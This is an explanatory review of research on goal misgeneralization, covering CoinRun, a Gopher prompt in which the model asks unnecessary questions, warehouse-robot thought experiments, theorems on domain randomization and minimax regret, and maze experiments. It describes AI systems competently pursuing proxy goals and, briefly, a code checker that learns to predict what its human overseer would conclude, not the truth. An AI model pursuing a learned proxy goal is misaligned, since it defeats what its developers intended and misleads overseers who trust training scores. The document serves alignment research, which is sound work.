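Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward and goal-directed behaviour. To check the definition, they used a world of 20 by 20 squares and calculated p<sub>agt</sub>(τ), the probability of a path τ for an agent with a goal, and p<sub>dev</sub>(τ), its probability for a device without one.

In this world a goal is a square to reach, and every accessible square has the same starting weight. Given a goal R, the agent takes the best step towards it except for a share ε of its steps, which are random. Since nobody knows ε in advance, the calculation averages over all its values:

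$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)=\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid R)\,d\varepsilon$$

A device detects only the kind of square ahead of it, such as empty or wall, and has a fixed response to each kind. The calculation allows for random steps in the same way and gives every possible device the same starting weight.

The researchers constructed the paths by rule, rather than taking them from trained agents, to imitate a policy trained with the goal always on one square. In the training condition, the path leads to the goal on that square. For goal misgeneralization, the goal moves but the path still leads to the old square. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorized a single route. It starts somewhere else and moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route, which it then follows. The robust policy goes directly to the goal wherever it is.

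The table gives the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p<sub>agt</sub> | −log p<sub>dev</sub> | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training condition | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the two natural-log probabilities differ by 15.9, so an agent is roughly eight million times as likely as a device to take such a path. The wandering path is improbable for both, but slightly less so for a device, and the probability that an agent produced it is only about 7%.

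The likelihoods do not separate a wrong goal from the right one, since the robust policy also counts as an agent. The low reward does that. The same calculation can then estimate which goal the policy is pursuing:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here η<sub>agt</sub>(R) is the starting weight of goal R, and the left-hand side is its weight after an observer has seen the path. For the misgeneralizing policy, most of the weight should move to the old square once the observer has seen several paths end there.

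The test worked on these four kinds of path, but the researchers designed them to be clear cases. The result also depends on what input the devices receive. A device that received its own position could list a move for every square and reach the old goal from anywhere without representing a goal. It would match the misgeneralizing path perfectly, but it would share its starting weight with an enormous number of other lists, so the test might still favor the agent explanation.

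### Could the agent have done the intended task?

Shah and colleagues also require that a little further tuning would make the system do the intended task well in the new setting. This seems likely in CoinRun, because an agent that can cross a level already has most of the skills it needs to reach a coin in the middle. The 2% result doesn't quite prove it, since those agents saw misplaced coins during their main training rather than in a short round of tuning afterwards.

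One of their examples shows the requirement clearly in a language model, without a game or reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten sample conversations about simple sums such as j + o − 6. In each sample, the computer requested the values of two unknown letters from the user and then gave the answer. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user replied.

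The model could do the arithmetic, so it was capable of the intended task. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. But every sample conversation included a question, and the model behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

Shah and colleagues also describe two games in which the agent's own success creates the new situation. In one, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step runs, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step runs. In the longer runs it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long runs.

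The short runs contained some evidence of the right goal, because the agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields. After training, it collected too many shields but did not ignore apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on runs of 200 steps.

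In the other game, the agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Early in training, it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back once the agent had cut them all down.

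As a robot becomes more skilled, it can reach situations where the intended goal and the goal it learned require different actions. A slow warehouse robot might always have orders waiting, so clearing the shelves and filling orders involve the same actions. A faster robot that had learned to clear the shelves could run out of orders and keep removing stock that nobody has asked for.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they caution that these are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The agent that followed a misleading bot between coloured spheres is stronger evidence, because it came from a project whose researchers were not trying to produce the failure.

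### The objection that goals and skills cannot be separated

Both definitions assume that observers can distinguish an agent's goal from its competence. Readers of Mikulik's note on two-dimensional robustness questioned this. One asked for an example of a capability failure that could not equally be described as a failure of the objective. A commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In an unfamiliar place, the search may be too hard, so the robot performs badly even though the reward its engineers wrote by hand has not changed.

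But an observer who assumed that this robot was planning perfectly would infer a different reward from its clumsy movements. The commenter attributes the general point to a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, which argues that behaviour cannot be divided into a goal and a level of competence without additional assumptions. In an extreme case, a robot that perfectly maximizes a reward R behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes −R, so an observer could never tell from behaviour alone which of the two it was.

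In a more realistic version of the problem, the warehouse robot takes every parcel to the east bay. That may be its goal, or it may be trying to follow the labels and misreading every one as "east bay". Its trips would look the same either way. If nobody can tell which explanation is right, why describe robustness with two axes instead of one?

The commenter replied that observers usually have more information than a record of behaviour. People can often tell when someone has failed through incompetence rather than different aims. The calculation with agents and devices also assumes that an agent usually takes the best step towards its goal, which rules out the robot that minimizes −R.

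Experiments can also help, and the commenter suggested fine-tuning or prompting the system. Engineers could briefly train the warehouse robot on parcels for one upstairs office. If it then delivered correctly to many other addresses, it could probably read labels all along, and its earlier trips probably reflected its goal. If it needed nearly as much training as a new robot, it had probably lacked the skill. The answer depends partly on how much training counts as brief, and this is the sort of reason Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

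In a comment under Mikulik's note, William_S proposes inferring a reward from a system's behaviour, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to match the first on that reward. This would make the measure of capability depend less on human judgement, but inferring the reward still requires a model of how behaviour relates to reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains that the usual models, such as perfect optimality, are too simple for human behaviour and may therefore cause systematic errors.

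The same could happen with a robot. If poor wheels make the robot slow on polished floors, a method that assumes perfect driving might infer that the robot's goal is to spend time on polished floors. The new system would then learn the wrong task, and the number of steps it took would be a poor measure of the first robot's skill.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to infer a unique goal from behaviour alone. It is much weaker when people can design a test in which the competing explanations imply different behaviour, as the researchers did with the permeable wall. The distinction between capability failures and alignment failures also matters. The commenter expects capability failures to be more benign and to disappear as systems get larger, whereas alignment failures may get worse.

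### Predicting the goal from the training history

Langosco and colleagues left open which proxies agents are most likely to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from the tasks it had trained on. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of them on a second object, which gave another 96 agents.

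The researchers ran each of the 108 agents through 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. In many of the tests, neither object was a training goal, so there was no correct choice, and the aim was to find out which one the agent would choose.

Each agent's choices between objects were fairly consistent, even though training had never constrained how it compared unfamiliar objects and it could have behaved erratically with them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. The scores correctly predicted about 90% of held-out choices, excluding near-ties.

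Some features had much more effect than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Brown and Young link the preference for shape to known biases of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. In the newer experiments, agents could also favour colour when the shape had a weak effect, as diamonds did. These results suggest that agents don't reliably favour shape over colour, even in simple mazes.

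Earlier training also had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent that already preferred red things learned much less about the shape of a second red object than an agent trained on that object alone.

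Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model that simulates training. An object's features form a list φ, and the agent's current preferences form a list w. The value of the object is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed ceiling, 1/τ:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{T}\varphi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\varphi$$

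The size of the change depends on 1/τ − v, the gap between the ceiling, 1/τ, and the object's present value, v. Suppose the ceiling is 1, all preferences start at zero, and the network learns every feature equally well without confusing them. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.5, split equally between the two features. Red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. An agent trained only on the red cross would have given cross 0.5.

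If the first object is a blue diamond, the red cross starts at zero and both of its features reach 0.5. Blue and diamond stay at 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers them. Psychologists use a similar model for animal conditioning. An animal that has already learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

To test the model fully, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. The model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88% of cases, or 79% when the researchers excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the most recent training task scored 77% on the first measure, so the last task alone predicted preferences noticeably less well than the whole history. A version that used all the tasks but ignored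 their order scored 87%. The order changed some agents' preferences, especially when the two objects shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network in small mazes, where colour and shape were the only features that could matter. It is unknown whether their model would work for a robot. If early preferences also persist in robots, engineers who retrained the warehouse robot on parcels for a west bay could not assume it had lost its preference for the east bay.

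## Why randomizing physics and appearance leaves the goal undetermined

Engineers may train a simulated robot on thousands of combinations of friction, load and lighting, but if the same actions achieve both the intended goal and a proxy goal in all of them, the robot may learn either one. The CoinRun training levels had this problem because they varied in many ways but always had the coin at the end.

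### Settings that make the task harder and settings that separate goals

A simulator setting can change how hard the task is, as friction does when a robot has to brake. It can also separate the intended goal from a proxy, so that a robot pursuing the proxy scores badly. Moving the coin in CoinRun separates the two without making the levels much harder.

Roboticists mostly choose which settings to randomize based on how they affect the task's difficulty. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which adapts domain randomization to AI agents that use software tools, lists textures, dynamics, masses, friction and sensor noise as typical choices in robotics.

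Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested the effect of randomizing five settings for these models: background, lighting, extra objects on the table, table height and camera position. Randomizing any one of them improved success in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on real robots. Randomizing table height and camera position helped most.

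None of the five variations changes what people ask the robot to do, but some still distinguish between goals the robot might have learned. Adding objects distinguishes "pick up the named object" from "pick up whatever is on the table". Moving the camera distinguishes "reach for the cup" from "reach for the left side of the image". Changing the lighting could also distinguish between two goals if a robot had learned to deliver parcels to the brightest spot in the room.

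Whether a setting separates two goals depends on which goals are being compared. Randomizing physics and appearance rules out wrong goals tied to whatever varies, but it doesn't rule out any others.

### Why the two goals tie

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Suppose the simulator can draw only scenes of this kind. Let π<sub>P</sub> be a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every scene, and π<sub>I</sub> one that is optimal for the intended goal. Both then earn the highest reward available in each scene λ:

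$$J_{M_\lambda}(\pi_P)=J_{M_\lambda}(\pi_I)\quad\text{for every }\lambda$$

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return J over the scenes. Two policies with the same return in every scene have the same average, however often each scene comes up. Widening the range of friction may lower their returns, but it lowers both equally. Having an adversary choose the scenes instead of drawing them at random doesn't distinguish the policies either, as long as the adversary can choose only from these scenes.

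Training therefore does not favor the intended goal. If a few scenes did distinguish the goals, training would favor the intended one, but perhaps too weakly to affect what the robot learns.

Even if the two policies earn the same reward, training may be more likely to produce one of them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, and randomization can affect which one that is. For example, strong variation in lighting makes colours harder to recognize, so a robot may come to rely on location instead. Wider randomization of appearance could then make a location-based proxy more likely, though this is only a conjecture.

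### A constructed example: the blue pallet

In this invented example, engineers train a robot to deliver parcels to a blue pallet in a warehouse that also has pallets of other colours. They generate 10,000 training scenes with random friction, load and lighting, but the blue pallet is by the door in every scene. In 5% of the scenes the parcel is too heavy for the robot to lift, so no policy can succeed in more than 95% of them.

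One possible policy takes parcels to the blue pallet, and another takes them to the pallet by the door, whatever its colour. Both succeed in 95% of the training scenes. They also succeed 95% of the time in a new building with unfamiliar floors and lamps, if the blue pallet is by the door there too.

The engineers then swap the blue pallet with a red one from the far wall. The first policy still scores 95%, but the second delivers to the red pallet every time and scores 0%.

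If the engineers test in the new building with the blue pallet moved in half of the scenes, and record only the overall success rate, the door-seeking policy scores 47.5%. A third policy that has the right goal but loses half of its competence on the new floors gets the same score.

| Policy | Training scenes | New building, blue pallet by the door | New building, blue pallet moved | Half of each |
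|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the blue pallet | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Goes to the pallet by the door | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Goes to the blue pallet, less competent on new floors | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The second and third policies score the same in training and in the test, so they have the same performance gap, but they need different remedies. Training on a wider range of floors could bring the third policy up to 95%. It wouldn't help the second, which already handles the floors. Generating ten million scenes instead of 10,000 wouldn't help the second policy either if the blue pallet were in the same place in every scene. The engineers could tell the two policies apart by reporting the two halves of the test separately, but they would need to suspect that the pallet's position mattered.

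### The general result

The pallet example is a case of a short theorem in Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main subject is how to train AI systems to report honestly what they know, but this result applies to any training task. It uses the following definitions:

- S is the set of conditions available in training, and σ is any one condition. U is the training objective, and Ũ is some other objective.
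- An agent is a rule that gives a policy for each condition. It is *robustly capable* on S with respect to U if its policy is optimal for U under every σ in S.
- The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if, under every σ in S, the two objectives have the same set of optimal policies.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some condition under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

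Suppose the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. Then training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every condition, inside and outside S.
2. Under each σ in S, its policy is optimal for Ũ. Because of the ambiguity, that policy is also optimal for U.
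3. The agent is therefore robustly capable on S with respect to U, so training may produce it.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a condition under which the agent does very badly on U. This condition must lie outside S, since inside S the agent is optimal for U.

In the warehouse, U rewards deliveries to the blue pallet and Ũ rewards deliveries to the pallet by the door. S contains every combination of friction, load and lighting, always with the blue pallet by the door. The proof still holds if we add more such combinations to S, because U and Ũ reward the same deliveries in each one.

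The argument depends heavily on the assumption that training may produce any robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues define this assumption in terms of what developers know, so it holds if, as far as the developers can tell, training might produce either agent. It can therefore hold even though real training methods favour some policies over others. Brown and Young, for example, found that their agents made consistent choices even between objects that training had never made them compare. An engineer could rule out the door-seeking policy despite the tie, but only with good evidence that the training method always favours colour over location.

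The theorem shows that a network can perform well under every condition in S and still have the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Estimating that probability requires experiments on what networks tend to learn.

Friedl and colleagues give an example unrelated to physics. Developers train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. In the training data, the engineer's labels are always right. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding more code that the engineer can judge correctly will not distinguish between them, even if it spans many programming languages and styles.

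### When better skills make the outcome worse

Ngo and colleagues warn that better skills can be harmful if the goal is wrong. Their concern is a policy that plans with separate learned models for predicting and scoring outcomes, when the scoring model is biased. PlaNet, an agent by Hafner and colleagues, also uses separate models for prediction and scoring. At every step it considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and refines its plan.

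The argument is a thought experiment that assumes, among other things, that the two models are separate, so that one can improve while the other stays biased. Many robots trained with domain randomization instead have a single network that turns observations directly into movements. Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such a network plans implicitly. Even if it does, engineers could not be sure that improving its predictions would leave its goal unchanged.

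Even if the robot has separate models for prediction and scoring, the training data may affect both. A bias towards the door will remain if engineers improve the robot's predictions by adding scenes with different floors. If they instead add scenes in which the pallets have moved, and train the scoring model on the rewards from those scenes, the bias may shrink as the predictions improve.

It also matters how bad a competent mistake is compared with an incompetent one. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a dropped parcel is worth 0, and a delivery to the wrong pallet costs k. A door-seeking robot reaches the door without dropping the parcel in a share c of its trips, and the blue pallet has moved in a share p of the scenes. The average value of a trip is

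$$V=c\,\big[(1-p)-kp\big]$$

A more competent robot has a higher c, which raises V if p is below 1/(1+k) and lowers it if p is above. If wrong deliveries carry no penalty, so that k is 0, extra competence never lowers V, but it doesn't raise V either if the pallet has moved in every scene. If k is 1, extra competence lowers V when the pallet has moved in more than half of the scenes, and if k is 9, when it has moved in more than a tenth of them.

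Ngo and colleagues warn that better skills can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. They can still be worth having if the learned and intended goals seldom conflict and a wrong delivery does little harm. Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent is a real case of harm, since it would usually have scored better by standing still.

### Is a moved goal just one more shift?

The most serious objection to this argument is that moving the pallet is a distribution shift like any other. A robot that succeeds when the floor changes but fails when the pallet moves is robust to one shift and not to another. Roboticists already know that policies can fail outside their training conditions, and they usually respond by training on more conditions. On this view, enough robustness would solve both sim-to-real transfer and goal misgeneralization, and alignment researchers have only given a new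 name to one kind of poor training coverage.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats moving an object as an ordinary change to the environment, in the same class as adding noise to a measurement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define goal misgeneralization through a shift from situations that mostly don't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy to situations that mostly do. A policy that scores close to the best possible on the intended goal after every shift must also do so after shifts of this kind, so its goal cannot misgeneralize.

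The objection is correct if two conditions hold. The first is that the shifts include distinguishing situations. Engineers can't test a robot on every possible shift, so they choose a list, and a result such as "robust across 50 floors and 20 kinds of lighting" applies only to that list. The door-seeking robot would pass this test even if the engineers added another 50 floors.

The second condition is that the score measures the intended goal in those situations. Suppose the real warehouse counts deliveries with a weight sensor under the pallet by the door. After the engineers swap the pallets, the door-seeking robot scores 95% and the robot with the right goal scores 0%. The test contains a distinguishing situation but ranks the wrong robot higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their results need a reliable reward in distinguishing situations, and warn that a reward function may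 be wrong in such unusual cases.

They also assume that once engineers identify distinguishing situations, they can train the robot in them. This is often easy in a simulator, where moving a pallet may take one line of code. It is harder if the simulator cannot represent the relevant difference, or if nobody has thought of it. If no distinguishing situation is available before deployment, engineers need other methods, such as letting the robot ask an expert when its surroundings are unfamiliar.

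The objection shows that robustness methods could affect goal misgeneralization, but not that existing robustness results cover it. Passing a wide range of tests is evidence about a robot's goal only to the extent that a robot with a different goal would have failed some of them.

### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model predicts what will happen when something changes one part of the environment. One might hope that a robot with this understanding would also learn the right goal, but the proof does not show that.

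The proof uses the agent's policy under many different mixtures of changes. At certain mixtures, the agent's best decision switches from one option to another. These switching points are enough to work out how the variables in the environment affect one another. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

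The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the agent's task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it weren't told. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision cannot affect its reward by changing the environment, so it covers a system that labels images but not a robot that moves parcels. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, and Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

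The theorem assumes that the objective is known and fixed. The shifts change only the environment, and the theorem applies only to agents that already do well on that objective after every shift, including shifts that move objects. An agent that meets this requirement has no problem with its goal. The door-seeking robot does not meet it if the objective is to reach the blue pallet. It could meet a similar requirement if the objective were to reach the pallet by the door, and it would then need an accurate model of everything that affects whether it reaches the door.

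In a converse result, Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective that depends on the model's variables. They suggest this could explain how training on a narrow task produces broad competence. But it also means that the robot can use what it knows about floors, loads and obstacles just as well to deliver to the wrong pallet as to the right one.

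Without a wide range of shifts, even an agent's model of the world may be uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows which outcome the AI is trying to maximize and has complete statistics on what follows each treatment. Patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper constructs two causal models that fit all the earlier data exactly. In one, the first treatment now succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, while in the other the rates are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose, because the AI could be using either model.

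Here we know the AI's objective but are uncertain about its beliefs. Seeing how it treats patients on the second drug would help show what it believes. The door-seeking robot is the opposite case, because its objective is uncertain. We might know exactly what it has learned about the warehouse and still not know which pallet it will choose after a swap.

### Why many robot tasks avoid the problem

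Randomizing physics does not determine the goal, yet walking robots generally go where people steer them. This is partly because their training usually varies the command independently of the terrain, so a robot that ignores the command loses reward.

The size of this loss is easy to estimate. Suppose a policy succeeds in a share c of its attempts when it follows the command g. If each command requires a different outcome, a policy that sees the scene s but ignores the command can succeed at most this often:

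$$c\cdot\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_g P(g\mid s)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the probability of the most likely command in that scene. If the scene always determines the command, the term equals 1, and ignoring the command does not lower the success rate. If four commands are equally likely whatever the scene, it equals one quarter. A warehouse robot that could succeed 95% of the time by reading its labels would then succeed less than 24% of the time without reading them.

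Three quarters of those training scenes are distinguishing, in the terms that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, even though no one looked for a proxy goal. Engineers presumably vary commands because they want a robot that can carry out all of them, and the protection against this wrong goal is a side effect. That protection is weaker when the commands are unbalanced. If nine labels in ten name the same pallet, a robot that ignores its labels can still succeed 85.5% of the time.

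Some newer training scenes tie the command more closely to the scene. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) includes simulated test scenes that each have a single command, such as moving a hammer to a white tray while a bottle and a bowl stand nearby. A policy trained on scenes like these could often infer the task from the objects alone. Among the first nine scenes, only two share all their objects. Both contain a purple sponge, a black mouse, a white mug and a white tray, but the command is to move the sponge in one and the mouse in the other. A policy that relied only on which objects were present could not do both.

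Random commands alone don't separate colour from location if each coloured pallet always stands in the same place. Suppose the parcel labels name four colours at random. A robot can't ignore the labels, but it can learn that "blue" means the pallet by the door and "red" means the one at the far wall. It would score 95% in training and go to the wrong places once someone rearranged the pallets. To prevent this, the engineers have to vary where the pallets stand as well as which colours the labels name.

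A velocity command leaves less room for this mistake. The reward compares the commanded velocity with the robot's actual velocity, so success means matching the command on any terrain. But a robot sent to a "blue" destination learns what the word means only from the objects that were blue in training, and those objects may have had much else in common.

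## Training on situations where the two goals conflict

If the blue pallet is by the door in every training scene, a robot that looks for the pallet scores the same as one that heads for the door. Moving the pallet away from the door in a single scene makes their scores differ, but one scene in 10,000 barely changes the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how rare such scenes can be before training stops teaching the intended goal, and whether choosing scenes differently can make up for their rarity. They proved two theorems and ran experiments that directly test whether domain randomization prevents goal misgeneralization.

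### Measuring how rare the conflict is

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "level" for each situation the simulator can produce, and write it as θ. They write V(π; θ) for the expected total intended reward of a policy π in that level. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible V by more than some constant C.

The definition uses "at least one" because policies that are equally good at the proxy goal can differ on the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to reach a piece of cheese, the proxy goal is for it to reach a corner, and walls block off the corner. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, whether they find the cheese or ignore it. The level still counts as distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeking mouse might happen to reach the cheese.

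The share of distinguishing levels in training is α, and their share after deployment is β. Goal misgeneralization is a particular danger when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training has limited time and computing power, so it rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it may produce any policy whose average score is within a tolerance, ε, of the best.

### Why a good average can hide the wrong goal

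Their first theorem concerns training that maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels, as domain randomization does. If scores run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, such training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment and loses more than βC on the intended goal. The proof builds the policy:

1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level. Where a level is distinguishing, pick one that does badly on the intended goal.
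2. In the other levels, this policy loses nothing, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the whole range of the score. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, which makes an average loss of more than βC.

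Suppose the blue pallet has moved in 1% of the training scenes, so α = 0.01, and ε = 0.02. A robot that always goes to the door loses at most 0.01 on average, so it still counts as near-optimal. The table compares it with two robots that have the right goal, one of which is slightly clumsy and loses 0.02 in every scene. After deployment, the pallet has moved in 90% of scenes.

| Policy | Average score in training | Average score after deployment | Largest loss in any scene |
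|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the blue pallet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the blue pallet, slightly clumsy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the door | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

An engineer who compared only the training averages would prefer the door-seeking robot to the clumsy one, but their order is reversed in the last column.

Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem, this one shows only what training may produce. Nobody knows ε for a real training run, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to calculate what share of conflicting scenes would be enough.

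### Minimizing the worst regret

The second theorem replaces the average with the largest loss. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its score and the best score achievable there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. It can be pictured as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and answers with the mix of levels Λ that gives it the most regret:

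$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the policy always goes to the door, the adversary will choose scenes in which the blue pallet is away from the door. Training on those scenes then penalizes the policy until it stops ignoring the pallet.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this game also scores within ε of the best possible after deployment. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. In the table, an ε of 0.02 admits the clumsy robot but excludes the one that goes to the door.

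This works even if nobody knows what the proxy goal is. It also works with an imperfect adversary, but if the levels it chooses fall short of the maximum regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The proof is short because the requirement is strong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix of levels must be a near-optimal solution to the minimax game. The theorems don't establish whether a practical algorithm can find such a policy.

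The choice of regret over the raw score matters because an adversary that looked for the lowest score could choose unsolvable levels, which would teach the agent nothing. An unsolvable level has zero regret, because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a score-minimizing adversary in a maze, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from their generator. The resulting agents did badly even in levels where the two goals agreed. Training for the worst case, which roboticists already do when they let an adversary push a robot, therefore helps with goal misgeneralization only if the adversary looks for avoidable failures.

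### Three mazes

For their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds based on earlier work, including games by Langosco and colleagues. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls.

- In *cheese in the corner*, the mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is normally in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to go there. In distinguishing levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
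- In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese normally sits on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In distinguishing levels, the two are usually apart, and the run ends when the mouse reaches either one.
- In *keys and chests*, the mouse earns 1 point for each chest it opens, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

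The researchers varied α from 1 level in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried α = 0 and α = 1. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

### How each method chooses its levels

Domain randomization draws every batch of levels from the fixed training mix, so if 1% of the levels in the mix distinguish between the two goals, about 1% of the levels the agent trains on will too.

The other methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which a second component keeps changing the training levels in response to the agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomization as a special case where this component assigns every level the same value and so picks at random. Dennis and colleagues proposed the regret-based version in 2020. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same levels and uses that agent's score in place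 of the best achievable score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later algorithms. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels and switches at random between two activities:

1. *Searching.* The program generates new levels from the training mix, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret. The policy does not learn from these runs.
2. *Training.* The program draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, trains the policy on them and updates the estimates.

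The store keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. This method can repeat a rare level many times, but only after the training mix has happened to produce it.

ACCEL adds a step after each round of training. It copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and stores the copies that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese or altered the number of keys and chests. A copy of a distinguishing level therefore stayed distinguishing, so one such level could produce many more.

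Both algorithms need the best score achievable in a level, and the researchers compared two ways to get it. The practical way is to use the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other is to compute the exact maximum with a program written for each maze, which for keys and chests had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection. In both cases, the regret is this score minus the agent's recent average score.

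### What the experiments found

In *cheese in the corner* and *keys and chests*, agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels distinguished between the two goals. In *cheese on a dish*, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found a great improvement in CoinRun at 2%, but had not tested anything between 0 and 2%.

The agents had kept their skills. They scored well in ordinary levels, and in levels that distinguished the two goals they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

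In most cases, the regret-based methods still worked when conflicts were rarer. In *cheese in the corner*, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

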